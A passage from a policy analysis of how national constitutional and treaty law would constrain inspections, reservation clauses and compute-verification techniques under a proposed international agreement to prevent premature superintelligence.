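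Negotiators can avoid relying on the exception by assuming that every inspection will need a warrant, which is a small burden for routine visits. Since 1967, American judges have been able to issue administrative warrants to inspectors who choose buildings by a neutral plan, even without any sign of wrongdoing at a particular address. An inspectorate that picked registered data centres at random could meet that test. A company must also have a chance to contest a demand for its records before it complies. The Fifth Circuit (2025) agreed with a lower court that a Texas law requiring immediate access violated the Fourth Amendment because it offered no such chance.

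Searches based on suspicion are harder to reconcile with the Fourth Amendment. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, examined the grounds on which a judge might allow such a search and concluded that the Justice Department would probably fail to satisfy the amendment. Stockton was more hopeful, arguing that judges could apply the lighter administrative standard to undeclared sites and that the treaty would excuse the United States if a judge still refused to allow the search.

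They also disagreed about remedies. Stockton wanted Congress to bar judges from halting inspections and to let owners sue for damages afterwards, while Hersey and Ventura thought such a bar would itself be unconstitutional. Congress chose the stricter course by providing for criminal warrants in the 1998 act. No challenge inspections have taken place, so no court has had to settle the argument.

The superintelligence draft would go further than the chemical treaty because officials from another party could inspect any person or vehicle leaving a suspected site during the 24-hour wait. Stockton had advised against searching private cars, and a judge would probably object to searching every engineer leaving work.

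Remote monitoring avoids physical entry but can still raise Fourth Amendment problems. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the U.S. government can probably require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. Forcing them to decrypt a customer's data may be a search, because the customer took deliberate steps to keep it private. Lu also argues that an order to build decryption tools would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

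The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees about privacy, comparing encryption to writing in code, which has never given a text legal protection from being read. But the Supreme Court has since taken a broad view of digital searches. In *Chatrie* it held that the government conducts a search when it collects the location data of phones near a particular place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment*. Chip counts reveal much less about people than location data does. But the superintelligence draft would also let inspectors rerun a declared computing job to check that the declaration was honest, which would require the customer's code and data.

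### Bans on publishing research

A ban on publishing AI research would face the highest barrier in American law. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it later. The Supreme Court's 1971 ruling on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, requires the government to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

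The government came close to meeting that standard in 1979, when a district judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether officials may treat privately created knowledge as secret from birth. The superintelligence draft is modeled on American nuclear secrecy and acknowledges that this question remains unresolved. The government would have a weaker case for blocking a paper on a more efficient training algorithm than for blocking a bomb design, since the harm would depend on what other people later built with the algorithm.

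An agreement could require a licence to release a model even where it could not control papers, because the licence is easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and no human reads. Even if a court treated a release as speech, the licensing scheme could survive with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify each refusal.

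Governments can also pay researchers to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and the superintelligence draft cites it as a precedent. Paying them raises no First Amendment problem, but it wouldn't stop a determined academic from publishing.

### Trade secrets, weights and testimony

Model weights are the most valuable thing that an inspector could leak. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that American law often protects weights only as trade secrets, because copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must compensate the owner if it takes them. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but a confidential inspection does not unless the information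 gets out.

This limit can require a government to pay compensation, but it seldom blocks a duty. In the 1984 case the court accepted a scheme that sent pesticide companies to arbitration over the value of their data. An appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that offered no compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law on disclosing training data, because the AI company xAI had not shown that the law's general disclosures threatened any secret. The company appealed. Stockton proposed an administrative process for paying such claims from American funds, though compensation for a leaked frontier model could be far larger than any the chemical industry might have claimed.

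Inspectors can also reduce the risk by inspecting less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. Limiting inspections may matter more in politics than in court, because companies can oppose them without winning a lawsuit. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets.

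The Fifth Amendment also protects people from having to incriminate themselves, which limits what inspectors can make researchers say in interviews. Stockton proposed giving witnesses immunity, so that prosecutors could not use what they were required to tell inspectors. Inspectors would learn more, but the government would find it harder to punish people who broke the rules.

### China's political reserve

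Chinese law contains limits at least as broad, but no court enforces them against the leadership. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's parliament, interprets the constitution and ratifies important treaties. Courts can't strike down statutes, and the Administrative Litigation Law bars them from hearing challenges to acts of state in defence and diplomacy.

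| Chinese law | What it provides | Effect on AI inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Law on Concluding Treaties (1990) | The Standing Committee must ratify treaties that differ from Chinese statutes | It can settle conflicts with other laws before China joins |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Nobody may give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval | A company would probably wait for approval before answering inspectors |
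| Foreign Relations Law (2023) | Applying a treaty must not harm sovereignty, national security or public interests | The government can refuse on very general grounds |
| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Covers secrets in science and technology, and secrecy officials settle doubtful cases | Officials can classify a training run |

Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law resembles the American president's power to refuse chemical inspections, but it applies to every treaty. Article 30 prohibits treaties that conflict with the constitution. *International Treaties in the Chinese Domestic Legal System* (Xue Hanqin and Jin Qian, 2009) explains that the constitution does not specify where treaties rank in domestic law, so their effect depends largely on individual statutes.

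China has kept most international courts out of its disputes. In 1972 it rejected the previous government's acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, and it often makes reservations to treaty clauses that would send disputes to the court. It refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea and called the 2016 award null and void. In 2025 it hosted the founding of an international mediation body in Hong Kong, which handles disputes only when the parties consent. The main exception is trade, where China has accepted WTO panels and joined the interim arrangement for appeals.

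China has been more willing to accept international inspectors than international courts. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars reservations to its articles, and has hosted chemical inspections since 1997. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, though it did not open its weapons programme to inspection.

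An AI agreement would therefore be easier for Beijing to accept if inspectors reported the facts and governments decided what to do about them. Other parties would find a Chinese refusal harder to predict than a German one, because they would have no published case law to base a prediction on. But no Chinese judge would block an inspection that the leadership wanted to allow.

### The EU's limits on signatures and tribunals

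The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them, and it leaves national security to the member states, as Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires. The EU could therefore accept a cap on commercial training runs on behalf of all its members, but France itself would have to agree to give access to a data centre run by its defence ministry. The exclusion adds signatures and ratifications to an agreement but does not rule out any obligation.

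A tribunal is more difficult. The EU treaties require the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, but in *Opinion 2/13* (2014) the ECJ found the 2013 draft accession agreement incompatible with those treaties. Under the draft, the European Court of Human Rights might have ruled on how powers are divided between the EU and its members, and members might have taken disputes about EU law there instead of to the ECJ. The European Court of Human Rights would also have reviewed some foreign policy acts that the ECJ may not review.

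The ECJ was protecting what it calls the autonomy of EU law. In *Opinion 1/17* (2019), it showed how a tribunal could respect that autonomy when it approved the investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada. That tribunal may consider EU law only as a fact, its reading of that law doesn't bind EU courts, and it can't question the level of public protection the EU has chosen. The EU also decides whether it or a member state will answer a complaint.

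An AI tribunal could work within these limits if it decided only whether a training run had exceeded the agreement's cap. It could not give a binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act or decide whether the EU or a member state was responsible for a violation. Negotiators who wanted a court with general authority over the parties' AI laws would have to leave the EU out or change the EU treaties.

### Checking a treaty before joining

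The ECJ could give both opinions because EU institutions and member states may ask it to check an agreement before the EU joins. If the court finds that the agreement conflicts with the EU's treaties, it can't take effect for the EU unless the parties amend it or the EU changes those treaties.

France has a similar procedure, which it has applied to powers much like those an AI inspector might have. In January 1999 the Constitutional Council, which reviews treaties on referral by political leaders or 60 members of either house, examined the statute of the International Criminal Court. The statute allowed the court's prosecutor to gather some evidence on French soil without French officials present. The Council held that this affected the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. Parliament added one sentence to the constitution that July, and France ratified the statute in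 2000. An AI agreement that let inspectors work unaccompanied might also require a constitutional amendment, though it might not if French officials always accompanied them.

In Germany, opponents of a treaty can challenge the law approving it before the president ratifies it. In September 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to join the euro area's rescue fund on two conditions. Germany's liability could not rise above €190 billion without its consent, and the fund's secrecy rules could not keep information from the German parliament. The member governments confirmed both points in a joint declaration two weeks later. Secrecy rules for AI inspectors could raise the same objection, and a similar declaration could answer it just as easily.

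Reviewing an agreement before ratification should make later refusals rarer, because it exposes conflicts while the parties can still change the text. French experience fits this, but Germany's Constitutional Court reviewed the Maastricht Treaty before ratification in 1993 and still refused to follow the European Court of Justice over bond purchases in 2020. The German court had approved the treaty's powers but later objected to how EU institutions used them. An AI inspectorate that could lower the training cap or add new inspection methods would create the same risk, and no court could review those decisions in advance.

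American courts don't give advisory opinions, so the United States has no equivalent. Government lawyers can partly make up for this. Stockton's study appeared nine months before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and recommended changes to both the text and American law. The final text allowed for constitutional limits on searches, which removed much of the conflict.

### Which duties drafting can save

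| Duty | Main limit | Can the parties meet it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Report chips and computing time | Few | Yes, with a statute |
| Admit inspectors to registered American data centres | Fourth Amendment | Yes, with administrative warrants |
| Show inspectors trade secrets | Fifth Amendment | Yes, with confidentiality and compensation |
| Make researchers answer questions | Fifth Amendment | Yes, with immunity |
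| Let inspectors read cloud customers' encrypted data | Fourth Amendment | Partly, with warrants or methods that leave the data unread |
| Open a suspected American site | Fourth Amendment | Partly, because a judge may refuse the warrant |
| Open Chinese state facilities | State secrets law | Yes, if the leadership agrees |
| Obey a tribunal that interprets EU law | Autonomy of EU law | No, unless the EU changes its treaties |
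| Stop private researchers from publishing | First Amendment | No, in most cases |

Most of the duties in the table need a statute, a warrant procedure or money, and a general constitutional reservation would only give governments an excuse not to provide them. The search of a suspected site is different, because a warrant means little unless the judge can refuse it. The treaty would have to accept some refusals, as Stockton proposed for undeclared chemical sites.

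The ban on publishing would be ineffective even if the United States joined with a reservation for the First Amendment. American researchers could still publish methods whose publication other countries had banned, and engineers everywhere could read them.

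## How four reservation clauses would work in an AI inspection

An AI agreement would most need a reservation clause for searches of suspected sites, because both judges and security ministries have reasons to refuse such searches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has no such clause. It is also the most detailed text published, so it is a good baseline for comparing the alternatives.

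### What the strictest draft requires

Under the draft, any party may request a challenge inspection of a place where it suspects dangerous AI work. The Executive Council decides on the request, and the host must open the site within 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. Because this could cause delay, the parties keep lists of approved inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, but the council can change that limit.

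The two published versions differ on who must approve an inspection. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the council 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority can order the inspection. In the November 2025 version, only the United States and China sit on the council at first, and both must agree. Each could therefore block any inspection of its own sites, but Norland, which has no seat, could not. Like the American veto over WTO judges, this veto works as an unlimited reservation for the states that hold it.

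If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also lets any party take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a party must first try milder pressure such as sanctions. It must also keep the action proportionate, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The council reviews each action afterwards.

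A state may withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under international supervision. This would stop a departing government from using the notice period to prepare a training run, but only if that government cooperates. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

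To protect secrets during routine monitoring of sensitive sites such as military data centres, the draft's technical body may rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The drafters admit that other parties might find this unfair. The article on challenge inspections has no such provision. It only requires inspectors to protect sensitive information and to report nothing beyond what concerns the agreement.

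The drafters are so strict partly because they think superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. The annotated version compares the danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but they believe their agreement could not tolerate one comparable failure. They also expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would reassure neither. And they doubt that current technology can replace physical access, because chip owners could tamper with remote monitoring.

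The drafters argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the drawbacks, including the risk that inspections leak secrets. Readers who think the danger is much smaller, or who expect to see it coming, will accept more refusals. In the annotated version, the drafters say they are not well versed in international law, and they give little attention to what happens when a national court objects. They cite the American act of 1998 as a precedent for making companies comply with a treaty, although section 307 of that act lets the president refuse inspections.

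### One inspection under four clauses

Suppose Norland has joined the agreement. Satellite images show a large building beside one of its naval bases giving off heat day and night, and the building draws well over 100 megawatts. That is enough for about 100,000 H100 chips, but Norland has declared no data centre there. A private company runs the building, and the navy is its main customer. Eastmark asks for a challenge inspection, and the council approves it.

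The draft has no reservation clause, so inspectors could enter the site two days after Eastmark's request, with one day for the council to decide and one for Norland to open the site. If Norland refuses, it has breached the agreement, and the council can move on to sanctions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that parties can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation and presume that it hides a worse one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But Norland would face that presumption even if it had nothing to hide. If its judges stop the inspection because nobody obtained a warrant, the government must disobey either its own courts or the treaty.

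A self-judging clause lets Norland's defence ministry answer within an hour that entry would harm national security, and nobody may examine the claim or set a date for it to expire. Eastmark learns very little, because a navy protecting an ordinary secret would give the same answer as a navy hiding a training run. The council has no breach to act on. The clause is meant to reduce friction, but it could make a confrontation more likely, because Eastmark can only watch the building more closely from outside or threaten protective actions, and has no moderate way to settle its doubts.

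Under managed access, Norland must admit the inspectors but may negotiate what they see. Wherever it keeps them out, it must use other means to address their concern, which is whether the building holds AI chips and whether anyone has used those chips to train a large model. Norland could cover the navy's equipment, let the inspectors count the racks with the screens switched off, and show them a year of electricity records. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, the inspectors would enter within five days and stay for up to 84 hours.

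If Norland refuses both access and every substitute, the other parties have good reason to suspect it, because an innocent host could easily have cleared itself. They can treat the refusal as a breach. If Norland offers something weak, such as electricity records that nobody can check, a panel would have to decide within a day or two whether the offer was good enough.

The fourth clause follows the German model. Norland defers to the inspectorate as long as it adequately protects secrets and individual rights, and Norland's constitutional court judges whether it does. The company that runs the building sues to stop the inspection. If the court follows the banana decision, the company must show that the inspectorate's protection has generally declined. Otherwise the court dismisses the case within days, and the inspectors enter almost as quickly as they would without a clause. If the court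 examines each inspection on its merits, as *Solange I* allowed, the case could take months.

A court that followed the German approach would object to several parts of the superintelligence draft. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower the training limits immediately, and the change lasts 30 days without the council's approval. In the November version, the United States and China can amend the agreement for every other party. Neither version provides a judge to authorise searches. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Such warrants might satisfy Norland's court on searches, but not on amendments.

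When Norland's court stops the inspection, the other parties learn almost nothing about the building, because the court ruled on the inspectorate and might have ruled the same way whatever the building contained. They can't punish Norland for a lawful refusal, but they can supply the missing safeguard and ask again.

A rough calculation shows how much a refusal should raise suspicion under each clause. Suppose the parties initially see a 20 percent chance that Norland is hiding a prohibited run. With no reservation clause, a guilty host might refuse 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 10 percent. Out of 100 cases, 18 of the 20 guilty hosts and 8 of the 80 innocent ones would refuse, so a refusal would raise the chance of guilt from 20 percent to 69 percent (18 ÷ 26).

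| Clause | Guilty hosts that refuse | Innocent hosts that refuse | Chance of guilt after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Self-judging | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Managed access, refusing every substitute too | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Deference, with a national court as judge | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The refusal rates are invented, but the result depends only on how much more often guilty hosts refuse than innocent ones. Fewer guilty hosts refuse outright under managed access because some would offer a misleading substitute instead. The clause therefore works only as well as inspectors can detect these substitutes. The last row assumes that the court is independent and that the navy didn't encourage the company to sue.

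### What a delay costs

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The superintelligence draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and bans further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second. If the 100,000 chips beside the naval base run at 40 percent of capacity, they perform 100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

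| Delay | Operations in that time | Compared with the limit for a new model | Compared with the limit for further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 times | 34 times |
| 10 days | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 34 times | 340 times |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The cluster would pass the main limit after about seven hours, so the draft's 24-hour deadline for entry is too long to stop a run in progress. In one day the cluster could do slightly more computing than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. No entry deadline can enforce so low a limit on so large a cluster, but inspectors who arrive quickly can still find the chips, the records and perhaps the finished model before anyone removes them.

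Switching the cluster off would work better. An agreement could allow Norland's court a month to decide, as long as Norland cut the power to the building in the meantime. Other governments could check this by monitoring the heat from the building, without seeing anything inside. Norland then couldn't use the cluster during the delay, though someone could still destroy records. The shutdown would also discourage refusals, because even an innocent navy would lose the use of its computers until it let the inspectors in.

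The permitted delay could also depend on the size of the site. At 40 percent use, reaching 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by the days they run). A site with 10,000 chips would need three days, and one with 1,000 chips would need 29. The 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored would need five years. A court could safely take two weeks over a site with 1,000 chips, but not over one with 10,000. A host could exploit this rule by splitting its chips among many sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would together have as many chips as the cluster beside the naval base, and inspecting each once would use up Norland's annual allowance.

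A higher limit would make delay less important. If the agreement capped runs at 10²⁷ operations, the same cluster would need almost ten months to reach the cap, and a 30-day delay would be about a tenth of that time. The drafters chose a low limit partly because AI developers keep finding more efficient methods, and cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continues, the same delay will become about three times as dangerous every year, even without better chips.

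### Techniques that reveal less

A state needs to reserve less when inspectors need to see less. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) gives an example from arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither team could enter the factory it monitored, so neither government had to show the other how it built missiles.

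The closest equivalent for AI may be the cables of a data centre. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and slow ones to everything else. The chips could then run existing models but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to see the wiring but none of the code, and existing equipment would probably need only minor changes.

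Other proposals would monitor data without revealing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a check at the link between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes, so a state can't later give a different account of what passed through. The method supplies raw evidence for other checks, and it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which rival governments would struggle to agree on.

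Special verification hardware would sit beside each AI chip. In one design, a secure processor saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the work that the owner declared. A protective enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a version within two years and then fit it to existing chips, but progress has been slower. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the state of work in mid-2026. Amodo is building a pilot that records the traffic on one rack of Nvidia chips and reruns some of the work to check it. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

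A state won't send its training code to a rival's computers, so inspectors need somewhere else to rerun its work. Researchers propose a small data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. Inspectors would pick random samples of the work that Norland declared, rerun them there and check whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility a tall order. It would have to satisfy two intelligence services, each expecting the other to have tampered with it.

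Privacy-preserving proofs are meant to remove even this exposure. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Norland could use one to prove that its chips ran only the declared program while keeping the program secret. Some Nvidia chips already have a more limited feature, a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government.

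| Technique | What inspectors need to see | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | The inside of the building | Ready |
| Locating chips by response time | Nothing inside | New, but possible with existing technology |
| Slow cables between groups of chips | The wiring | Probably needs only small changes |
| Traffic recorders and sample reruns | Recorded traffic and samples, through vetted devices | Pilots on single racks |
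| Jointly guarded data centre | Samples of the work, on shared premises | Not yet available |
| Proofs and security features in chips | Only the result | Not secure against a determined state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | People, not equipment | Ready, but with uncertain results |

The rating for visits comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which adds that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The rating for response times comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away by optical fibre. Response times can confirm where a declared chip is, but they can't reveal an undeclared one.

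No single technique is enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could verify an agreement on its own. They judged in 2025 that the layers relying on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could still get around the technical ones.

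A reservation that removes some layers would make a hidden run harder to detect. Suppose each of the six layers would detect the run half the time, independently of the others. The run would then escape all six one time in 64. If Norland could keep inspectors out of the building, the inspectors would lose the traffic recorders, the sensors and the interviews, and the run would escape the remaining three layers one time in eight. In practice, the layers would sometimes fail together, for instance if one official knew about all of them.

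Most of these techniques apply only to data centres that a state has declared. At those sites, they could make a broad security exemption unnecessary, since inspectors would see little that needs protecting. The building beside the naval base has no recorders because Norland never declared it, so inspectors have to go inside. The techniques are even less useful for a ban on research. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and he knows of no reliable way to detect all clusters of that size.

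### What past treaties chose

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 95 percent of the mechanisms, and 5 percent (3 of 61) used inspectors from an international organisation. In treaties with more parties, 47 percent (18 of 38) used international inspectors. These inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

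All ten promises in the database not to interfere with other states' satellites and similar means of surveillance came from bilateral treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. A multilateral AI treaty with such provisions, like the superintelligence draft, would therefore be unusual, though perhaps less so than these figures suggest. The draft cites similar wording in the nuclear test ban treaty, which many states have signed, and the database may classify that clause differently.

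The figures show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether it worked. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so there are fewer than 99 independent examples. Still, the figures suggest that the choice of inspectors depends mainly on the number of parties. An agreement between only the United States and China could follow Votkinsk, with each side's officials at the other's sites, while one that included Norland would probably need an inspectorate. Any secrets would then pass through the inspectorate's staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector could leave for a much better-paid job with a rival of a company he or she had inspected, and Norland's court might reasonably want the inspectorate to control that risk.

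They also found that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns in data on electricity, chip sales or cloud computing should trigger an inspection automatically. Under this rule, inspectors would have gone to the building beside the naval base even if Eastmark had been afraid to request an inspection.

### If a great power refuses anyway

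Many people would say these clauses don't matter, because the United States or China will refuse an unwelcome inspection whatever the text says. The November draft gives each of them a veto, which comes close to confirming this. Diplomacy so far gives little reason for optimism either. In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes AI safety talks between the two countries as vulnerable to worries about access and verification.

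The objection holds for a government that has decided to cheat and expects to win by cheating. No clause will make such a government admit inspectors, and the draft's protective actions would hardly deter it. The draft asks parties not to treat these actions as provocations, but a military strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and both governments know it. The threat of a strike, the draft's most severe penalty, is therefore least credible against the states most able to build superintelligence.

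But the agreement's text still determines whether a refusal is a breach. Under a self-judging clause, the refusing government has complied, and its allies can say so. Under a clause requiring managed access, the same refusal is a breach, so the other governments can lift their own limits or stop selling that government chips without breaking the agreement.

Most decisions about access also don't involve a confrontation between heads of state. Officials decide every week how many racks to show and how much to cover up, and a rule requiring a substitute for everything withheld lets inspectors insist on one. Routine chemical inspections in the United States have apparently gone ahead despite section 307.

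Negotiators can also arrange some of the access before any dispute begins. Once recorders and sensors are in place at declared sites, a government that wants to hide something has to remove or tamper with them, which other parties can notice. The drafters mention stronger devices, including chips that work only while several countries approve and switches that would let each country shut down the other's data centres. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and a military that depends on those chips would be even warier.

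For the two largest powers, reciprocity is probably the best remaining incentive. Each wants to see inside the other's data centres, and each could respond to a refusal by denying access to its own. American inspectors could watch Votkinsk because Soviet inspectors were in Utah. Access would be harder to balance for AI. The United States has more large data centres than China, so an equal number of visits would leave a larger share of American computing unseen.
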